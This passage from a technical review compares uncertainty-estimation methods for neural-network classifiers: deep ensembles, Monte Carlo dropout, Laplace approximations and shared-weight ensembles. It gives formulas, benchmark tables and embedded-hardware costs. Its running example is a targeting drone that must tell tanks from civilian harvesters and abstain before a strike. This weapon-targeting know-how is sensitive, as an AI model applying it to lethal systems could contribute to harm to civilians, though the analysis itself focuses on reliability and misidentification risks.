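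The main comparison also matched accuracy instead of size. Making every layer of a network four times as wide increases the number of weights between layers about sixteenfold, so the widened network would have roughly four times as many weights as the four-member ensemble it matched in accuracy.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) compares ensembles with single models of the same total size. It analyses random-feature models, which are simplified networks with a fixed random hidden layer and a trainable last layer. An ensemble of M small models, each with D hidden features, makes similar predictions to one model with M × D features, provided that D exceeds the number of training examples, so that each small model can fit the data perfectly. This happens because the small models' predictions scatter around the prediction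 of an infinitely wide model. Averaging M of them reduces the variance by a factor of about M, and so does giving a single model M times as many features.

The spread among members therefore shows how much the prediction would change if the model were larger. Dern and colleagues argue that this spread matches a standard Bayesian uncertainty only under special assumptions about the features. Their proofs cover simplified models that predict numbers, and their experiments used small neural networks on house-price data, so their findings plausibly extend to image classifiers, but this is unproven.

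The question matters most when memory is fixed, because an ensemble must store M complete sets of weights. A Jetson module has room for an ensemble of small detectors, but a designer with 5 MB of on-chip memory might have to choose between one 5 MB network and five 1 MB networks. Dern and colleagues' result suggests that both options would have similar accuracy if the 1 MB networks can still fit the training data. On a small microcontroller they probably can't, so the equivalence no longer applies and the designer has to test both.

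The single network would need only one forward pass, though a longer one. It would provide no disagreement score, so any warning would have to come from its class probabilities. The ensemble has a practical advantage in development because training one network to match it is not always straightforward, as Abe and colleagues concede. They suggest the choice may depend on the budget for weights and computation.

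### How many members are enough?

Each new member improves the ensemble less than the one before. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured this on ImageNet using the error rate, the share of images for which the class ranked most probable was wrong.

| Members | Error rate | Improvement over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17% | |
| 2 | 20.46% | 1.70 points |
| 3 | 19.71% | 0.75 points |
| 5 | 19.10% | 0.61 points |
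| 10 | 18.68% | 0.43 points |

The first five members supplied almost 90% of the improvement that ten did. The formula for the variance of an average explains the pattern. If each member's prediction has variance σ², and the correlation between any two members is ρ, the variance of the average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

More members shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged. With a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60% of its original value and ten reduce it to 55%, but no number of members can reduce it below 50%. The ImageNet errors follow nearly the same pattern. The curve 18.3 + 3.9/M is within a quarter of a percentage point of all ten measured values, which suggests that even a very large ensemble of these networks would have misclassified around 18% of the images.

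Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, cite an earlier benchmark that also found five members sufficient. A larger ensemble is harder to run on a drone, because ten members take twice as long as five if their passes run in sequence.

Five members may be enough for accuracy but too few for a reliable disagreement score. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that small ensembles give less stable estimates of variance. Suppose that 80% of all possible training runs would produce a network that confidently labels a certain harvester "tank", and the other 20% one that confidently labels it "truck". The chance that all five members come from the first group is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten members it is 11%. The developer trains the ensemble once and copies it to every drone,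 so in a third of cases every drone in the fleet would have five members that agree on the wrong label.

### When all members are wrong together

Members of a deep ensemble tend to make the same errors. If their errors were independent, five members that are each right 90% of the time would all be wrong on only one image in 100,000. Fort and colleagues calculated how often two networks would give different labels if their predictions were unrelated except through their accuracy. For two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, their formula gives about 19% of images. In their experiments, even independently trained networks disagreed less often than the formula gives for their accuracy.

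The most important thing members share is the training data. If every tank in the training set is in a field, and the set contains no harvesters, all five networks may learn that a large vehicle in a field is a tank. New random starts don't add the missing images. Mislabelled images and simulated vehicles that look different from real ones also mislead every member. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* notes that highly correlated members produce low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong, and that measuring ensemble disagreement doesn't involve explicitly comparing a new input with the training inputs.

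Members usually share an architecture as well. According to *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025), common training techniques may make them still more alike. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the data too closely, can improve each member but limit how much the members differ. Sharing weights can reduce these differences further. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble, a popular memory-saving design, performed much like a single network.

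Making ensemble members more diverse does not necessarily improve their predictions. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* describes how members trained together can become more diverse without predicting better on new data. Abe and colleagues combined different architectures of similar accuracy, but these mixed ensembles did not perform better on shifted images than their accuracy on familiar images predicted. Different architectures still learn from the same images. A different sensor or separately collected data might reduce the shared errors further, but only if the new source contains evidence that the old one lacks.

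Developers can measure shared errors directly by leaving some vehicle types out of training, showing them to the finished ensemble, and counting how often all members give the same wrong class with high confidence. An average disagreement score can hide these cases, because high disagreement on vehicles that are easy to recognise as unfamiliar raises the average even when every member confidently classifies a harvester as a tank.

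## What does Monte Carlo dropout save, and what does it lose?

Monte Carlo dropout gets its varied predictions from a single network, so it needs only one training run and one stored set of weights, while a deep ensemble needs one of each for every member. Researchers disagree about what the uncertainty score from dropout measures.

### From training aid to uncertainty score

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does poorly on new ones. For each training example, the software sets the output of each unit in a layer to zero with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate. The pattern of zeros is called a mask, and every example gets a new one. Since any unit may be missing, training favours weights that give the right answer without depending on any one unit. Engineers ordinarily turn dropout off after training, and a scaling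 factor keeps each layer's average output the same. The network then always gives the same output for the same image.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on. The software runs the network T times on one image, with a new mask each time, and averages the class probabilities:

p̄(y | x) = (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, Wₜ)

Here Wₜ is the set of weights that remain active under mask t. The entropy formula used for an ensemble also gives the disagreement among the passes.

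Suppose a network chooses between "tank" and "truck", and its last hidden layer has two units. Unit A adds 3 to the lead of the tank logit over the truck logit, and unit B subtracts 1. With dropout off, the lead is 2 and the network assigns "tank" a probability of 0.88. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the software doubles the output of any unit that stays on. The four possible masks, or combinations of on and off units, are equally likely.

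| Units left on | Lead of "tank" | Probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.98 |
| A only | 6 | 1.00 |
| B only | −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |

The average over the four masks is 0.65, and the disagreement is 0.36. The ordinary output of 0.88 did not show how heavily the answer depended on unit A.

### The variational argument

Gal and Ghahramani argued that this average approximates the Bayesian one. They used variational inference, which replaces the true distribution over weights with a simpler one, q, and adjusts q to be as close to the true one as possible. For dropout, q has a very restricted form. Each layer has one matrix of ordinary weights, M, and a random mask z deletes some of its columns:

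W = M · diag(z), where each zⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

Drawing a mask is therefore the same as drawing a sample of weights from q. The standard measure of the distance between q and the true distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and minimising it is equivalent to minimising:

−Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, W)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term penalises poor predictions on the training examples, averaged over masks. Dropout training already gives an unbiased estimate of this term because it uses one random mask per example. The second term keeps q close to the prior, which describes the plausible weights before any data arrive. With a Gaussian prior, this term is approximately weight decay. An engineer who trains a classifier with dropout and weight decay has therefore already fitted q.

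The formal result concerns a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that assigns probabilities to whole functions, and it assumes dropout before every layer of weights. Training adjusts only M, so the dropout rate stays at the value the user chose, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) points out. Several of the objections below start from that fact.

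### Ten passes, or fewer than two

Monte Carlo dropout does not reduce the number of forward passes. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs and considered ten enough for a reasonable estimate. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* identifies this repeated sampling as a particular difficulty on embedded systems. If one forward pass took all of the Karlskoga drone's 30 ms, ten in sequence would take 300 ms, during which the drone would fly 6 metres.

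Gal and Ghahramani note that the forward passes can run concurrently in the time of one, but this requires a processor with enough idle capacity. A GPU can process ten copies of an image as a batch, loading each weight once for all ten. This helps when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, but the GPU still does about ten times the arithmetic of a single pass.

A cheaper arrangement restricts dropout to the end of the network. Everything before the first random mask gives the same result on every pass, so the software can compute it once and store it. If a fraction f of the computation comes after that point, T samples cost:

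(1 − f) + T × f

If dropout is used only in the last 10% of the computation, ten samples take 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 passes, slightly less than an ensemble of two. On the same assumption about the Karlskoga drone, that is 57 ms instead of 300 ms. If dropout starts halfway through, ten samples take 5.5 passes.

Gal and Ghahramani trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, with dropout only before the last fully connected layer, and then showed it 12 images of a progressively rotated 1. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. The outputs of 100 passes varied very widely on the two images it labelled 5, so a user could have rejected that label.

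Late dropout does not capture uncertainty about the earlier layers. If those layers produce the same features for a combine harvester as for a tank, every mask operates on tank features and the passes will probably agree. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2020 study by Brosse and colleagues in which last-layer dropout clearly improved on softmax confidence but recovered only part of the benefit of full dropout or a deep ensemble.

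### Risk or ignorance?

Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, objected in 2016 that the spread of dropout predictions need not shrink as data accumulate, so it measures risk (aleatoric uncertainty) rather than ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). A score meant to reveal gaps in training has to shrink as new data fill them.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that copying every training example a thousand times doesn't change the spread of dropout's predictions. Training minimises an average loss over examples and masks, and the copies leave that average, and therefore the best weights, unchanged. A Bayesian calculation that treated the copies as new evidence would become much more certain. They call the result "somewhat contrived", since nobody trains on exact copies, but it isolates the problem that the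 dropout rate does not depend on the data.

Gal responded by letting the dropout rate depend on the data. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, he shows for linear regression that the best rate falls to zero as data become unlimited, so that q shrinks to a single point, as a Bayesian distribution should. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that a fixed rate is a defect, because the model can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which eventually spoils its predictions. Their method replaces the on-off masks during training with a smooth approximation, so ordinary gradient training can adjust a separate rate for each layer. One term in the training objective pushes the rates towards 0.5, with less influence as the dataset grows.

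In a test on noisy points scattered around a straight line, epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimate of the noise approached its true value as the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points. The learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4.

This partly answers the objection. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that learned rates improve the approximation, but note that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it comes to the exact Bayesian answer. *Deep Insights* also reports mixed results. In one experiment, a dropout rate of 0.5 scored better on the training objective than no dropout, but the network without dropout predicted new data better.

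For a weapon, it matters more whether the uncertainty score rises on unfamiliar inputs than whether it falls with more data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this by training small networks on points from both ends of a wavy curve, leaving a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network fitted by slow sampling both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends, but the dropout network's uncertainty stayed nearly constant everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts made the uncertainty grow where data were missing, but that combination is an ensemble and needs several training runs.

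Gal and Ghahramani had found the opposite on atmospheric carbon dioxide records. Dropout uncertainty increased beyond the end of the data, at least in ReLU networks. Network size may explain some of the conflict. Gal and Ghahramani used hidden layers of 1,024 units, while Djupskås and colleagues used 32 in the curve test, and *Deep Insights* suggests that larger models give more uncertainty far from the data. If so, the method would be weakest on microcontrollers, which can hold only small networks. But these are all curve-fitting problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say further experiments are necessary before anyone rejects the method.

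### Is the method Bayesian at all?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout is essentially not Bayesian. In one test, they built a curve from ten overlapping bumps of unknown height, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The exact solution spreads probability smoothly over all possible heights. Dropout can only keep or delete each bump, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves. The true curve was not among them, so dropout assigned it zero probability.

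A deep ensemble of five networks also puts all its probability on five points, so this alone is not a strong reason to distrust the score. The location of dropout's points is a more serious problem. Once training has chosen M, every other point is a copy of M with some entries set to zero, whether or not the data support that version. Le Folgoc and colleagues show that dropout produces many separate peaks even when the true distribution has only one. Part of the spread among passes therefore comes from the method's design.

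*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) had already offered a different defence, one that does not rely on variational inference. It interprets the random masks as a prior belief about how strongly each unit's weights should shrink towards zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest a similar interpretation, in which dropout changes the model by adding a prior that favours few active weights. On their reading, though, the software draws masks from the prior without updating it on the data, and it keeps only a single best estimate of M. The method can then have a Bayesian motivation and still poorly represent the uncertainty that remains given the data.

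### Choosing the rate and the layers

The dropout rate affects the size of the score directly. If a unit contributes an amount c to a logit, and the software scales up the surviving units to keep the average at c, the variance of that contribution is:

c² × p/(1 − p)

At a rate of 0.1 this is 0.11c², and at 0.5 it is c², nine times as much, even though the network's weights are the same. Retraining at the new rate changes the weights and can offset the effect. Gal and Ghahramani found almost the same uncertainty at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 once one type of network had trained for long enough. A threshold chosen at one rate may still be wrong at another, so the developer has to reset it after any change in the rate.

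Developers often choose the dropout rate for other reasons. According to *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021), most applications use an arbitrary value, often 0.5, or search over a grid of candidates. In one such search, described in *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and the researchers selected 12.5%. The rate that gives the best accuracy on familiar data may not give the best warning on unfamiliar data.

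Each layer can have its own dropout rate. With five candidate rates for each of ten layers, there are almost 10 million combinations, and Gal and colleagues note that researchers therefore try only a few, which may worsen calibration. When Gal and colleagues used their method to learn the rates on small tabular datasets, the rate for the input layer always fell to practically zero. Djupskås and colleagues also did not apply dropout to the inputs, because removing one of only a few input values could destroy essential information.

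### Failures on embedded systems

Deployment tools can remove dropout without an error message. Frameworks such as PyTorch have an evaluation mode that turns dropout off, and engineers normally export networks in that mode, so the exported program may contain no dropout. All T passes then give identical outputs, and the disagreement is exactly zero for a tank, a harvester or a blank frame. A developer who overlooks this would mistake the zero for perfect certainty. Switching the whole network back to training mode can cause another error, because batch normalisation layers, which rescale values, then use statistics from the current images instead of the ones stored during training.

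Many modern image detectors are trained without dropout. Dropout is easy to add afterwards, but the variational argument no longer applies because the weights weren't trained to work with units missing. Accuracy may drop, and the spread of predictions may mostly reflect damage from the missing units. Gal and Ghahramani claimed only that their method works on networks already trained with dropout, so other networks need retraining.

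Random masks also make decisions vary from run to run. In the two-unit example, the average probability of "tank" over all masks is 0.65, so a weapon that abstains unless the average exceeds 0.7 should always abstain. With ten random masks, however, the average would exceed 0.7 about 36% of the time, and with 100 masks about 8%. A tester could repeat a trial with the same software and image and see a different decision. This complicates certification, because testers can no longer tell from one successful trial what the software does with that image. An investigator could not reproduce the decision behind a mistaken strike unless the drone had recorded its masks.

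Using the same random seed every time would make the results repeatable but not more accurate, because the ten chosen masks could be among the 36% that give the wrong decision.

### Fixed masks

In *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020) choose a small set of masks before training, which removes the randomness at inference. Each training example gets one of these masks at random, and at inference the network runs once per mask. The same image then gets the same score every time, apart from small rounding differences between processors. Because the masks are now ordinary constants, there is no reason for an export tool to delete them.

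Durasov and colleagues also try to make the predictions less alike. With ordinary dropout, any unit may have to work with any other, which in their view pushes all the masked networks towards the same answer. A few fixed masks allow groups of units to specialise. A setting S controls how much the masks overlap. Each mask keeps M units out of a layer of M × S, so two random masks share M/S units on average and together cover 2M − M/S. Dividing the first number by the second gives the approximate overlap:

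overlap = 1/(2S − 1)

At S = 1 the masks are identical and the method reduces to one network. The overlap between masks is a third at S = 2 and a fifth at S = 3. As S grows, the masks barely overlap and the members resemble separate networks. Using a very large number of masks reproduces Monte Carlo dropout.

Less overlap leaves each member with fewer units. With S = 2, a layer of 300 units gives each member only 150, so the designer has to accept weaker members or widen the layer. Durasov and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that match deep ensembles with a fraction of the training time and memory. Gillis and Trappenberg are more cautious about such designs in general, because sharing weights tends to limit how much members can differ.

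This method needs as many passes as dropout with the same number of samples, but the passes fit easily into a batch. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a study of software agents that learn by trial and error, the method produced its predictions in a single batched call to the network and ran faster than dropout. A small embedded processor with no idle capacity would gain much less from batching.

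## Can a Laplace approximation add uncertainty to a network that is already trained?

A Laplace approximation can add uncertainty to an ordinary trained network without changing its weights, whereas Monte Carlo dropout needs a network trained with dropout and a deep ensemble needs several training runs. To make the approximation, the developer measures how sharply the training loss rises around the trained weights and converts this into a spread of plausible weights. The most common version adds one small calculation to a single forward pass, but it can flag an unfamiliar object only if the network's earlier layers represent that object differently from familiar ones.

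### From curvature to a Gaussian

In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) trace the Laplace approximation to the eighteenth century and credit David MacKay with first proposing it for neural networks, in 1992. They argue that it should be used much more widely because it takes little computation and performs about as well as more popular methods.

Training minimises a loss L(θ), which combines the prediction errors on the training images with weight decay. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, so the trained weights θ* are the most plausible setting in their neighbourhood, and the plausibility of any other setting is proportional to exp(−L(θ)). At θ* the loss has no slope, so close by it is roughly quadratic:

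L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ A (θ − θ*)

A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the curvature of the loss in every direction. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so:

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ*, A⁻¹)

A Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian over the weights, centred on their trained values, with the inverse of the loss curvature as its covariance. The variance is small where the loss rises steeply, because a small change in the weights worsens the predictions on the training images, and large where the loss is flat, because many weight values fit equally well.

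The curvature is A = H + λI, where H comes from the training images and λ is the prior precision, the inverse of the prior's variance. The λI term adds the same curvature in every direction.

Suppose a network separates tanks from trucks using two features. The first is active in many training images, and the loss on those images has a curvature of 99 with respect to its weight. The second was never active in training, so the curvature for its weight is 0, and weight decay has pulled that weight to 0. With a prior precision of 1, the Laplace approximation gives the weights variances of 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01 and 1/(0 + 1) = 1. The training data reduced the first weight's variance to a hundredth of its prior value and left the second's unchanged.

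### Making the curvature matrix smaller

The full Hessian of a network with 3 million weights has 9 trillion entries, which would take up 36 terabytes as 32-bit numbers. It can also contain negative curvature, which would imply a negative variance. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix solves the second problem by treating each logit as a linear function of the weights. In a two-class network, each training image contributes:

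p(1 − p) J Jᵀ

Here p is the predicted probability and J lists how strongly the logit responds to each weight. This contribution is never negative. Its first factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so images near the boundary between the classes determine the weights most strongly.

Further approximations reduce the size of the matrix. The diagonal version keeps one variance per weight and ignores all correlations between weights. The Kronecker-factored version keeps correlations within each layer but approximates them with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full matrix has about 69 billion entries, the two factors together have 524,288, and the diagonal has 262,144.

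Daxberger and colleagues compared these versions on a small network trained on pictures of clothing. When they tested it on handwritten characters, the AUROC was 0.832 for the diagonal version, 0.836 for the Kronecker-factored version and 0.876 for the full Gauss–Newton matrix. The full matrix doubled the prediction time, and it is too large for most networks.

The last-layer version fixes every layer except the final one, so the earlier layers just convert each image into a list of features. The logit is then exactly linear in the remaining weights, and the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the true Hessian of the prediction errors. Daxberger and colleagues recommend a Kronecker-factored last layer as the default for trained networks. They found that it usually performed better than treating all the weights as uncertain, which tended to fit familiar data less well.

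A last-layer Laplace approximation is also much faster at prediction than one covering all layers. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig timed predictions on a set of CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network took 1.2 seconds and the last-layer version took 1.7. Diagonal and Kronecker-factored versions covering all layers took 100 and 151 seconds, because they ran the whole network with each of 20 samples of its weights.

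All-layer versions can avoid sampling, but they then need the derivative of each logit with respect to every weight for every new image. This requires a backward pass, which software for embedded chips often doesn't include. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this pass as an obstacle to using such a method where computing resources are limited.

### From a logit to a softened probability

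With two classes, the last layer produces a single logit. Its mean m is the ordinary network's output, and its variance v depends on the image's features φ and the covariance Σ of the last-layer weights:

v = φᵀ Σ φ

The predicted probability should average over all the logits this Gaussian allows. That average has no exact formula for the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), but a very similar S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution, does have one. Using that curve gives:

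p ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

For m = 4, the probability falls as the variance rises:

| Variance v | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.65 |

In the two-feature example, let the weights be 1 and 0, and suppose a tank produces the features (4, 0). Then m = 4 and v = 4² × 0.01 = 0.16, which gives a probability of "tank" of 0.98. A combine harvester that produces (4, 5) has the same m, because the second weight is 0, so the ordinary network would give 0.98 to both. With the Laplace approximation, the second feature raises v by 5² × 1 to about 25, which lowers the harvester's probability of "tank" to 0.77.

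The correction moves the probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so a two-class network keeps its original answers. With more classes, a common extension divides each logit by its own factor, which can change the answer. Suppose "tank" has a logit of 4 with a variance of 25, and "truck" has a logit of 2 with no variance. The scaled logits are 1.22 and 2, so the top class changes from "tank" to "truck".

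A mean of 1.22 with no variance also gives a probability of 0.77, so the software should record v as well, to tell an unfamiliar image from an ambiguous one. It can estimate disagreement by sampling logits instead of whole networks, which in Daxberger and colleagues' tests made predictions only about 20% slower.

### Storing the covariance

For 512 features and one logit, the covariance has 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries, or 1 MiB in 32-bit numbers. With K class logits, the last layer has 512 × K weights and its full covariance has (512 × K)² entries, so storage grows with the square of K. The Kronecker-factored version stores only 512² + K² entries.

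| Logits | Full covariance | Kronecker-factored | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two classes) | 1 MiB | 1 MiB | 2 KiB |
| 10 | 100 MiB | 1 MiB | 20 KiB |
| 100 | 9.8 GiB | 1.04 MiB | 200 KiB |

A Jetson module has enough memory for the Kronecker-factored version in every row of the table. Many microcontrollers don't, although a network with 64 features and one logit would need only 16 KiB. For the image classifier that Daxberger and colleagues tested, the method increased memory from 11 MB to 12 MB, while a deep ensemble of five needed 55 MB.

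Calculating v for one logit takes about 262,000 multiplications, a very small part of a typical forward pass. But a detector may score thousands of possible boxes in each image, and each box has its own features, so the software would have to calculate v only for the few boxes that remain after filtering.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that an ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as its input is multiplied by a growing factor δ. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig later proved that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights keeps the confidence below 1. Once the scaled input reaches the outermost linear region, the features grow roughly in proportion to δ, so the mean m grows with δ and the variance v with δ². The formula divides m by a quantity that depends on the square root of v, so the growth cancels. If m = 4δ and v = 25δ², the confidence levels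 off at 0.78.

For any input, the limit is at most:

σ( ‖μ‖ / √(πs/8) )

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the last layer's weight vector and s is the Gaussian's smallest variance in any direction. The proof covers two classes and ReLU features, and uses the approximate logit formula. Like Hein and colleagues' theorem, it concerns inputs scaled towards infinity, so it does not directly cover a harvester photographed at normal brightness.

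Even where the theorem applies, the ceiling may be too high to help. In the two-feature example, ‖μ‖ is 1 and s is 0.01, which gives a ceiling above 0.999999. More training data usually shrinks the variances and raises the ceiling further.

Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with ten classes on random noise multiplied by 2,000. The last-layer method reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on this noise from 98.7% to 17.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But average confidence stayed at 99.9% for a network trained on handwritten digits. A Kronecker-factored approximation over all the layers reduced that network's average confidence to 55.6%.

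### Choosing the prior precision

The prior precision normally follows from the weight decay used in training, but developers often adjust it afterwards while keeping the trained weights fixed. In the two-feature example, changing only this number gives:

| Prior precision λ | Probability of "tank" for the tank | Probability of "tank" for the harvester |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
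| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

The tank's probability is the same in every row, so a developer who tuned λ on tanks alone would have no reason to prefer one value to another. Kristiadi and colleagues consider tuning on familiar validation images inadequate for this reason. They instead chose a value that gave high confidence on familiar images and low confidence on random noise. But a value that works on noise may not work on civilian vehicles, so a targeting network's developer would do better to tune λ on vehicle types left out of training.

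Daxberger and colleagues' default method chooses λ without validation images. It picks the λ that makes the training data most probable after averaging over the weights, and the Laplace approximation also gives an estimate of this probability. In the example, the chosen λ is about 0.99. This value depends only on the first weight, so using it amounts to assuming that the undetermined weight is probably of similar size.

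In a real network, reducing λ also lowers confidence on familiar images, because they too activate features whose weights are poorly determined. In Kristiadi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, average confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9% on house numbers and from 97.1% to 92.8% on familiar images. Changing λ, like changing the dropout rate, requires resetting the abstention threshold.

### When an unfamiliar object produces familiar features

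The main weakness of the last-layer version is that it treats the features as certain, as does dropout confined to the end of a network. If the harvester produces the same features as the tank, (4, 0), then m is 4, v is 0.16 and the probability of "tank" is 0.98. No choice of λ can separate the two objects. Distance-aware networks, a different design, constrain the earlier layers to make such matching features less likely.

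Gillis and Trappenberg list this as one of two limitations. The other is that the method assumes a Gaussian with a single peak. Even a version that covers all layers describes only the neighbourhood of one trained solution, while the members of a deep ensemble come from several. A developer can fit a Gaussian around each ensemble member, but this again requires training, storing and running several networks.

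Daxberger and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-10 network show how little the default version may improve detection:

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence, ordinary network | Confidence, Laplace | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 77.5% | 70.6% | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 71.3% | 63.8% | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 79.3% | 72.6% | 0.901 | 0.901 |

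Average confidence fell by about seven percentage points on each set, but AUROC hardly changed. Lowering the confidence of familiar and unfamiliar images together does not change their ranking. The method helps an abstention rule only if v rises more for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones. A deep ensemble raised AUROC by 0.036 on house numbers and 0.013 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is the closest of the three to the harvester problem. Familiar-looking features would explain the lack of improvement there, but the experiment did not test this.

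### Fitting requires the training images

The data part of the curvature is a sum over training images, so a developer needs those images as well as the network. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), which applies the method to faults in electricity supply, notes that a model file alone is not enough. Its fit took only one pass through the training data and less than two minutes on a server GPU, but an armed force that buys a drone without the training set can't redo the fit for the drone's network.

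The Gauss–Newton matrix uses the network's probabilities instead of the correct labels, so a reviewer could compute it from unlabelled images from another source. The Gaussian would then describe those images, not the training set. If they included harvesters, the curvature for the harvester's features would rise and v would fall, even though the network had never learned to recognise harvesters.

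The covariance is also specific to one set of weights, so Scaleout's approach of retraining on field data and sending out updates would require a new fit each time. Converting the network to 8-bit arithmetic changes its features slightly, so the developer should fit or at least check the covariance on the converted network.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Software is no longer much of an obstacle, since Daxberger and colleagues released a library for PyTorch and *laplax* (2025) provides one for JAX, another common framework. Results on detection of unfamiliar images were mixed in the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. The table shows AUROC, averaged over three runs. "Similar" means unfamiliar images chosen to resemble the training classes, and "different" means images from more distant collections.

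| Method | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, different | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

On ImageNet, the Laplace approximation matched the deep ensemble and clearly beat the single network on the more distant images. On CIFAR-10, it was no better than the single network. The starting weights may explain part of this difference. Hofman and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch but fine-tuned their ImageNet networks from published weights, which may have made the ImageNet ensemble's members more alike.

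The ImageNet gain was also much smaller on images similar to the training images, where temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, did slightly better. The Laplace approximation was worse than the single network at ranking such images by how likely it was to misclassify them.

Daxberger and colleagues found a similar pattern for calibration in 2021. In one test, on satellite photographs from regions and years absent from training, the Laplace approximation was better calibrated than the ordinary network but only about as well calibrated as temperature scaling. The test did not cover unfamiliar classes, because all the images showed known types of land use.

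There is no known public test of a Laplace approximation on a Jetson, a microcontroller or an FPGA. The electricity-supply study used a server processor to represent an edge device and left tests on real edge hardware to future work. The processor took 12.8 seconds to explain one classification using 100 weight samples, or 1.3 seconds using ten. Those times include many runs on altered versions of the signal, so they are a poor guide to how long one uncertainty score would take.

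The closest result on embedded hardware is for a different Bayesian method. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* describes variational networks on ARM processors, which are common in small devices. It replaces repeated sampling with one forward pass that carries a mean and a variance through every layer, and reports that this change and compiler optimisation together give speedups of up to 4,200 times. These networks need special training from the start, so the technique can't simply be added to an existing detector.

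The Laplace approximation is also harder to apply to detectors. Daxberger and colleagues' default suits networks that end in a fully connected layer, but YOLOv8 ends in convolutions that score many positions in each image. A developer would have to adapt both the fitting and the calculation of v before measuring either on a drone's computer.

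## Do ensembles that share one network still behave like ensembles?

A deep ensemble of four networks stores four full sets of weights and needs four forward passes per image. Shared-network ensembles reduce storage, computation, or both by sharing weights between members or running them together. But if the members have too much in common, their predictions no longer differ, and the ensemble misses the same unfamiliar objects as a single network.

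| Design | What the members share | What differs | Cost that falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | One full set of weights | Two short lists of multipliers per layer | Memory |
| Shared backbone | The early layers | The later layers, or only the last | Memory and computation |
| MIMO | Nearly all weights and one forward pass | Parts of the first and last layers | Memory and computation |
| Packed-Ensembles | One forward pass | The weights, in narrower networks | Memory and computation |
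| Distillation | Everything, since one network remains | Nothing | Memory and computation in use, but not in training |

### BatchEnsemble

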